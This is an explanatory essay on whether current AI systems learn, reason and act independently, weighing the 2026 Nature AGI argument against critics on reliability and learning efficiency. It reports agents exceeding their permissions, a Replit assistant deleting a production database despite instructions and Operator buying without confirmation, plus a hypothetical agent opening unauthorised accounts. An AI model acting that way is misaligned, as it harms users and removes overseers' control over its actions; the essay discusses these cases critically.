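# Have AI systems already reached reliable learning, reasoning and independent action? The evidence and how to judge such claims

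## What the claim says and what could count as evidence for it

Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece. Developers have built them into systems that also prove theorems, write software and operate other programs. In 2026 a group of scholars argued in the journal *Nature* that such systems already have general intelligence. Critics reply that the systems are capable but unreliable, or that their test scores do not show general learning and reasoning. The disagreement is about whether current systems can learn, reason and act independently, and how reliably they do so.

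Working with Anthropic's model Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026 (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Computers checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that the best models still missed some elementary questions on repeated attempts. Several models, for example, miscounted the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. These findings are compatible, because a system can achieve a hard result once without getting easy questions right every time.

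### How a model becomes an agent

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Developers set the weights by training. In the main stage, a program runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Models for harder problems then go through a further stage, which usually has two parts, according to *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026). First, the developer gives the model selected examples of step-by-step reasoning to imitate. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

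A model's weights stay fixed after training until the developer trains it again. During use, the model also draws on the text in its context window, which holds the user's request, any accompanying documents and what the model has written so far. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the context window to working memory and the weights to a store of long-term knowledge. Experiments from 2024 showed that a model whose training text stated that A is B often could not work out that B is A. For example, it might name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name. Models had no such trouble when the facts were in the context window.

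Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf liken this reasoning text to pen and paper. A model that must answer at once has only one pass through its network, and theoretical work shows that one pass is too little for many problems that need a sequence of steps. Each step the model writes goes into the context window, where the next pass can use it. Testers can limit how much of this text a model writes, and the same model can fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a higher one.

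A model needs additional software, called a harness, to act on anything outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a bug in a program to be fixed. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The model writes a command to run the program's tests. The harness executes the command and copies the error message into the context window, and the model writes a correction. This loop continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it. A harness can also save notes outside the model and fetch them later, which van Duijn and colleagues compare to a person using a notebook.

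A model that acts in this way, over many steps and through tools, is called an agent, though *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on the model's control over its own process and tools. OpenAI's definition includes both independence and success, so anyone who calls a product an agent in that sense has already accepted part of what is in dispute.

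It also matters whether a claim is about the model alone or the whole system it is part of. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the mathematical function that its weights and architecture define. They treat everything else as a background condition of the test, even the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. Other researchers credit abilities to the whole system. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Models failed to coordinate in the game until researchers added explicit reasoning and verification steps, which brought play to a reasonable level. So the claim that AI can play Hanabi is true of the system but doubtful of the model alone.

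### Learning, reasoning and independent action

Learning is improvement at a new task from experience, so evidence of learning has to compare later attempts with earlier ones. A high score on a first attempt is not evidence that the finished model learns, because it may only reflect what training had already put into the weights. Unless the developer trains it again, a model in use has fixed weights and can improve only through text, either in its context window or in notes that the harness saves. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of improvement is enough.

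Reasoning means reaching conclusions by steps that would carry over to new cases. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with addition. One model might memorise many sums and their answers, while another might learn a general procedure for adding. Both would do well on familiar sums, but only the second would do well on unfamiliar ones. A model can be good at addition even if its procedure differs from the one people use.

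According to *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a single accuracy score on a fixed set of questions mixes language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and genuine reasoning, so the score alone cannot separate them. The paper proposes generating new problems, varying their size and the amount of irrelevant detail, rewording them without changing their meaning, and looking at where the model begins to fail. New problems reduce the role of memory but do not remove it, since a model may have become familiar with how the generator builds them.

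Independent action means finishing a task without human correction and within the permissions given. The permissions condition excludes some behaviour that would otherwise look like success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both systems were autonomous in Lassiter and Bent's sense of being able to operate without external guidance, but neither case counts as independent action because both systems exceeded their permissions.

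A system may have one of these abilities without the others. A model could solve a hundred hard problems by sound reasoning without getting better at solving them, and an agent could complete a routine job alone with very little reasoning.

### Competence and performance

Test results are evidence about an ability, but they can mislead. To deal with this, cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 for knowledge of language, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. In Millière and Rathkopf's version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from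 nerves despite knowing the material.

Research on grammar shows how test conditions can contribute to a model's failure. In the sentence "the keys that the man by the doors carries are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although other nouns are nearer. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the unequal conditions.

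A model can do well on a medical imaging benchmark by using a shortcut. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, still without any X-rays, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model was released a year before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. Its correct answers came from cues in the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark was built.

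The same researchers ran four frontier models on six other image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding until someone has measured how well the model scores without the visual material. The rest of the models' accuracy did depend on the visual material, however, and the result does not show that models ignore images when they have them.

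Since errors occur in both directions, van Duijn and colleagues warn that one passed test does not establish a capacity and one failed test does not disprove it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. A determined defender could abuse this rule by blaming any failure on the prompt, the time limit or the tools. Researchers can check such an excuse as Lampinen did, by changing the suspected condition and repeating the test. If the model still fails after several such changes, the excuse becomes less plausible.

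Researchers can also check whether a model's internal activity encodes the relevant information, then alter that activity to see whether the answers change accordingly. Van Duijn and colleagues regard such interventions as the strongest evidence for claims about cognition, but report that this evidence is scarce even for models on their own and almost absent for agents. Nearly all the evidence about the systems now in dispute is therefore behavioural.

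How much the distinction between competence and performance matters depends on who is asking. A philosopher who wants to know whether machines can reason should care about competence and excuse failures caused by an unfair test. A hospital considering an X-ray system needs to know how it performs in the hospital's own conditions. If the system fails there because an image is blurred or a file format is unusual, its underlying competence doesn't help the patient.

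### Capability, reliability and the wording of a claim

A capability is something a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Some writers, such as Harding and Sharadin, use a stricter definition, in which a model has a capability only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. Part of the disagreement over what AI "can" do comes from this difference in definition. The weaker definition is useful because it keeps reliability a separate question.

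Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues derive it from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divide it into four parts:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter, for instance when a customer writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription".
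- Predictability: its stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.
- Safety: its failures do limited harm.

Learning, reasoning and independent action may each be reliable or unreliable. For example, an agent's learning is unreliable if it applies a correction in one run but repeats the old mistake in the next.

Most published scores report pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves on a single attempt, which does not measure reliability. Two agents can both have an expected pass@1 of 95% on a set of 100 tasks but fail in different ways. Agent A solves the same 95 tasks on every run and always fails the other five. Agent B has a 95% chance of solving each task on every run. Users of agent A can find out which five tasks to keep away from it, while users of agent B have to expect an error on any task.

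Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on every task. Over many runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B about 0.81. An agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside a measure of capability.

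Small changes in the wording of a claim can change what evidence it needs. Suppose a retailer is considering having an AI agent handle its refund requests.

Some successes under good conditions are enough to support the claim "The agent can handle refund requests." *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a minimum success rate, so that lucky guesses don't count as stable capability. That minimum should depend on how much harm a wrong attempt does. A low rate can be enough in mathematics, because a proof checker can easily discard a thousand bad proofs and one good proof settles the question. Refunds call for a higher rate because a retailer can't discard wrong payments in the same way.

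"The agent usually handles refund requests" is a claim about how often the agent succeeds, so pass@1 is the right kind of evidence for it, as long as the test requests resemble those the retailer receives.

Testing the claim "The agent handles refund requests every time" requires repeated runs, on the same requests and on reworded ones. A high success rate can still fall well short of "every time". If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each request right, and its errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct decisions in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

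"The agent handles refund requests unsupervised" means that no employee is there to catch its errors. Test runs in which a person stepped in to help cannot support this claim. Neither can a record of final outcomes alone, because the agent may have reached a correct refund by opening accounts it had no permission to open. The severity of errors also matters more without that employee. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely in 99% of runs and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. Before the retailer withdraws its staff, it needs to know the largest wrong payment the agent could make as well as the share of requests it gets right.

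## The case that AI systems have already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, concludes that current large language models amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. The paper is by two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, a machine learning researcher, Mikhail Belkin, and a linguist, Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego.

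Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023. They compared the language models of that time to ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. Later computers were much faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. Chen and colleagues also treat generality as separate from reliability.

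### What general intelligence requires

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a system with general intelligence can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then describe general intelligence by its breadth, meaning ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and its depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They set no exact threshold and argue from clear cases instead. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it, despite being far better at arithmetic.

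According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they also say that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject. Experts make mistakes even in their own fields, and no person has mastered everything. A machine does not have to work like the human brain, because the brain is only one way to build an intelligent system. Nor does it have to surpass people, which would make it superintelligent. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

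The next step in the argument is that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. We do not "peer inside their heads", in the article's words, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Suppose a new colleague answers unfamiliar questions, corrects mistakes and explains a difficult proof. The colleague might have memorised every answer in advance, but understanding better explains the whole record. Chen and colleagues want people to apply the same standard to machines.

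Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that their own starting definition of general intelligence is anthropocentric too, because it measures a system against what humans can do. Since some of what humans do involves moving and handling things, a system without a body might be highly intelligent and still fall short of it, unless the definition covers only tasks that need no body.

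### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a text conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they recognised the actual humans.
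- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

According to Johnson, they hold that the leading models have already reached the Turing-test and expert levels. Their conclusion does not require models to reach the superhuman level, because very few people reach it either.

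Success in conversation is the weakest part of this evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite reports that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. The argument has to depend mostly on expert-level performance, because being charming in conversation does not help a system solve an olympiad problem.

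Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are relevant to whether AI has reached the superhuman level. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Hundreds of further results followed in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they were right, the proof contains the kind of breakthrough that the superhuman level requires.

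In late November nobody could yet tell whether the proof contained new ideas. It was 17 million lines of computer code, and Williams reported that its length and rough state hid any ideas it might contain. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct them. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand a proof and share it. That standard bears more on how much mathematics has gained from the result than on how able the system is, because the system helped to settle a question open since 1859, whether or not anyone can follow the argument.

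Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If solving a problem of the highest importance is enough to reach the superhuman level in mathematics, a mathematician and a model have reached it together. The evidence is weaker for a model working alone, and weaker still for fields where no program can check each step.

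### How well the replies to objections work

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, of which five bear most directly on learning, reasoning and dependable action.

Critics have long called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. If that were all they did, they should fail on truly new problems. In the discussion under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter argued that the models can only fill the gaps between examples they have seen, and saw no reason to expect original proofs from them. Models produced such proofs within the year. Aaronson, who makes fun of the parrot label in his title, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* after the October results that the papers contained "clever new ideas", and he expected mathematicians who understood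 those ideas to find many uses for them. The models may still lack understanding in some deeper sense, but critics can no longer cite failure on new problems as evidence for that view.

Another objection is that language models have no world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A model that can predict what happens to a glass of water when someone tilts the table would pass. Ali Hasan, writing on Daily Nous, says this overlooks John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and gives sensible answers in Chinese without understanding them. The reply is reasonable as a practical test if the model could not have read the answers, but it does not refute Searle,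 because Chen and colleagues assume that the right answers are enough.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about agency less convincingly. They grant that current models do not form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, thought this reply too hasty, citing a view on which general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting how one pursues them. The oracle comparison does show that a system could be intelligent without initiative, but it gives little support to claims about independent action, because accurate answers are no evidence that a system can finish a long task by itself.

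Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, where the rules stay the same. But the reply does not address tasks with few examples to learn from, such as an unfamiliar game that must be learned overnight, where how efficiently a system learns matters.

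The last of the five is hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that it is becoming less common and that people also have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes can be completely different in kind from human ones. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends. The reply does show that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence, since otherwise no person would be intelligent. But someone who has to rely on a model's answers also needs to know whether its errors are easy to anticipate, and the fact that people make errors too doesn't settle that.

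### Whether intelligence is the best explanation

Several philosophers and scientists accept that the models perform well but deny that this shows they are intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could give every right answer in a typed conversation without any intelligence. He thinks the example shows that good answers alone cannot prove intelligence, even if, as critics usually reply, the table would be larger than the visible universe. He adds that an inference to the best explanation must use all the available information, which, when we judge other people, includes the fact that they have brains like ours. He compares this to buying fruit, where a glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

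Maudlin is right that the machine's origin is relevant evidence. But Chen and colleagues need only show that intelligence is the most plausible explanation of the behaviour, not that the behaviour guarantees it. A look-up table is not a better explanation, because no actual model is large enough to store an answer to every possible question.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. We do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know in general terms how language models work, because they built them to predict the next piece of text.

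The difficulty with Vannacci's argument is that "predicts the next piece of text" describes the task a model learns, and a model could do it in very different ways, such as memorising sums or learning to add. Bergen, one of the four authors, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's reasoning would also, oddly, remove the need to call anyone intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of cells and signals.

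The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the whole method is mistaken. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026), he calls the definition in *Nature* circular because it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which are usually understood as tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from imitation. Stage magicians use ordinary methods such as sleight of hand, so nobody concludes that real magic is the best explanation for a trick, however good it is. In his view, computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. This is a claim about the nature of minds, so no future test result could count against it, and it can't be used to predict which tasks a model will complete.

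*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) identifies a different circular argument. Developers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so that resemblance proves little. This is a serious objection to the Turing-test level, where judges assess the appearance of thought. It has less force where success depends on something other than appearance. Salvaggio accepts this for software, since code either runs or does not. The same applies to computer-checked proofs.

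*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on the philosopher P. D. Magnus's blog, objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a mix of related abilities and AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The post also objects that "AGI" brings to mind the robots of science fiction, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. Assessing each ability separately avoids both problems.

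### The charge of moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of shifting their objections each time AI succeeds. Häggström (2026) gives an example in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Less than a week after the Riemann announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI could not be creative because no AI had ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this standard almost impossible to meet for now, because mathematical problems take years to acquire such prestige and the best models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

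The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of whether AI solves only those famous problems that happen to suit it, because people had named it in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on this point. Earlier successes had left the question open, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Few expected a proof so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050. In 2024 Gary Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it.

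Marcus now calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI. Whether he is moving the goalposts depends on what standard he set before. Marcus cites a 2024 prediction that methods with checkable results would help mathematics more than other fields. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who include Marcus, in turn accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which concerns the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. A critic who has held to that standard since 2007 is not moving the goalposts by denying that proving theorems shows AGI. The charge is fairer against anyone who treated a particular feat as the mark of intelligence until a machine managed it. Critics can guard against the charge by saying beforehand which result would change their minds.

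### Jagged AGI and faster progress than expected

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, makes a more qualified claim in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Mollick defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, since computer use is only part of them. By this standard, Mollick considers Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". It is often as good as an expert, but it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

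Mollick gave the model difficult jobs from different fields. One was to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Mollick could find no public instructions for doing this, but the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt. Another job was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year while taking twenty minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about public projects before bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Such a plan from a team of MBA students would have impressed Mollick, but Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

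The gaps were clearest in taste and judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The model also interpreted poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's feedback but corrected none of them unprompted, which is a weakness for independent work. Mollick adds that the unevenness is no longer about simple errors, but the miscounted coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this is not true of every task. Mollick's trials were also mostly single runs that one experienced user chose and judged.

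Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar view of the pace of progress from repeated measurements. METR tests how long a task AI agents can complete, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

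Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR had few very long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Cotra also suggests that agents might not need ever longer horizons to complete very large projects. A year of software work usually divides into shorter pieces, so agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks might split a project of any size among themselves. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. The agents would also have to be consistent, because one bad piece can make a project fail if every piece is needed.

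Chen and colleagues ask whether an ability is present, and for that purpose all 14 tasks count. Johnson reports that they regard perfect reliability as a commercial demand beyond what we ask of individual people. That is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but employers do not choose a bookkeeper on intelligence alone, because a brilliant person can keep careless accounts. A retailer could accept the whole argument in *Nature* and still not know how often an agent would pay the wrong refund.

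## The case that they have not

Critics of the claim in *Nature* make two arguments. The first is that current AI systems, though capable, are not reliable enough to work alone. The second is that skill is not intelligence. Evidence against one argument may not weaken the other. If an agent kept a company's accounts for ten years without a mistake, that would counter the first argument, but the agent's skill might still come entirely from its training. A system that could learn any new card game in an evening would counter the second, even if it sometimes broke the rules.

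### What engineers require of a dependable system

Rabanser and colleagues base their argument about reliability on industries where a failure can kill people. Before approving a system, regulators there want evidence that it is consistent, robust, predictable and safe, as well as evidence that it works well on average.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times for the computers in reactors. A protection system that reacted in time on average, but was sometimes late, would break such a rule.

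In these industries, a robust system should lose some performance under bad conditions but not fail abruptly. The FAA therefore requires aircraft sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. To make failures predictable, the nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong, and engineers often build in a safe mode for moments of high uncertainty. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to stop and ask a person when it is likely to be wrong. The FAA's safety target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

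An average success rate does not measure any of these properties. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each completing 80% of its tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, while the second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No company would treat the two as interchangeable, even though their success rates are the same.

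They also describe a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, but the chatbot's answer gave no sign of doubt. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages and rejected its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The chatbot was much older than current models, so the case is weak evidence of how often they make such errors. But it does show that a company can be ordered to pay when nobody catches its chatbot's error.

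The comparison with aviation has limits, because most office work does not endanger lives. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, so not every agent has to meet an aircraft's standards. Moderate reliability may be enough if a person reviews each result, which is how AI coding assistants became popular despite their errors. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. Consistency is also undesirable for some purposes, such as brainstorming, where a tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

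Chen and colleagues could accept all this, since the argument challenges only claims that agents can already work without supervision.

### Whether more capability is enough

Until models are perfect, two of them can have the same accuracy and fail in very different ways, so separate tests of reliability are still useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree that reliability would follow from capability in a perfect model, making such tests redundant. A model that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can report complete confidence every time without being wrong. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the models improve.

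The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker half of this answer. If agents became almost perfect at handling refunds, their failures on a new and harder benchmark would not matter to a retailer that wants an agent for refunds.

The objection is also partly right for models that are not perfect. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, an agent with an overall success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)². At 60% success this minimum is 0.04, so the agent could be almost completely inconsistent. At 95% the minimum is 0.81 and at 99% it is 0.96, so a very capable agent must also be fairly consistent.

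Robustness and safety have no such minimum. A 99% success rate on a benchmark doesn't limit how far the rate can fall when customers word their requests differently, or how much damage the other 1% of cases can do. More capability may well improve both, but someone has to measure whether it has.

The measurements so far support the critics. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months, while accuracy rose quickly. The critics' general claim would be wrong if reliability began to rise as fast as accuracy across different kinds of task. To show that an agent is reliable at a single job, testers would need to find that it keeps succeeding when they repeat and reword the requests, hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong, and does only minor harm when it fails.

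### Work that is hard to check

Success rates also depend on which tasks the testers choose. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Programs can quickly check the results of verifiable tasks, such as formal proofs or code with tests, whereas assessing open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question, takes human judgement.

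These critics take AI seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan described AI as "normal", a category in which they include electricity and the internet. With Bommasani, they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that progress on verifiable tasks can be used to predict how soon AI will be able to do everything else.

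There are good reasons to expect AI systems to be less reliable on tasks whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt. After training, an agent that can test its own work can also discard its failures. An agent writing a business strategy has no comparable test, and a bad strategy can look convincing for months.

Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on their own trials of open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. These first results are evidence of a gap, but one round of trials cannot show that it is growing.

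The best evidence against this case comes from work like Mollick's, because no program could have checked the business plan Claude Fable 5.2 produced. But the weaknesses Mollick found were also in open-ended matters of taste and judgement.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research trials regularly with better models and harnesses, so later results could refute their view. It would be hard to defend if expert reviewers began to accept papers that agents had produced without help, and if agents improved as fast on other open-ended work as on verifiable tasks.

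### Intelligence as efficient learning

The second argument would apply even to a system that never failed. The AI researcher François Chollet gave it a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet compares systems that have reached the same level of skill. In simplified form, the measure is:

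intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond the situations the system practised on. Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it practises, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. The full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks and accounts for the different courses of training a system might follow.

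Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge of card games and reach the same level of skill at a new one, the first after ten games and the second after ten million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Chollet concludes that skill alone is a poor measure because developers with unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, can raise a system's skill at a task as high as they like without making it any better at learning. Language models have learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. On this view, a high exam score might reflect how much they have read.

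Chen and colleagues' example of the slow chess master is one answer. A defender of AI could add that the long training happens only once, and that the model may then learn many new tasks from a few examples in its context window, much as people learn quickly thanks to what they inherit from evolution. But Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge as well as experience, so the training text still counts even if it is called an inheritance. The comparison with evolution helps the defender's case only on tasks for which the text contained little relevant information.

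Chollet's definition is also a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". An employer who needs a translator may not care how many books the translator had to read, but learning efficiency matters more when the work keeps changing.

The claim that models' skill comes only from extensive training on relevant tasks would be wrong if they matched people on tasks their training could not have covered, after no more practice than people need. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this kind of comparison, and models' scores on them have risen steeply. The scores alone do not settle the question, because the comparison also requires knowing how much relevant training the models had.

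### Uneven skills

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is a sceptic whose position has changed. In 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that AI systems could not transfer their skill to any domain beyond their training. They had been discussing a system that learned to play an Atari game but had to start learning again if someone moved the paddle slightly.

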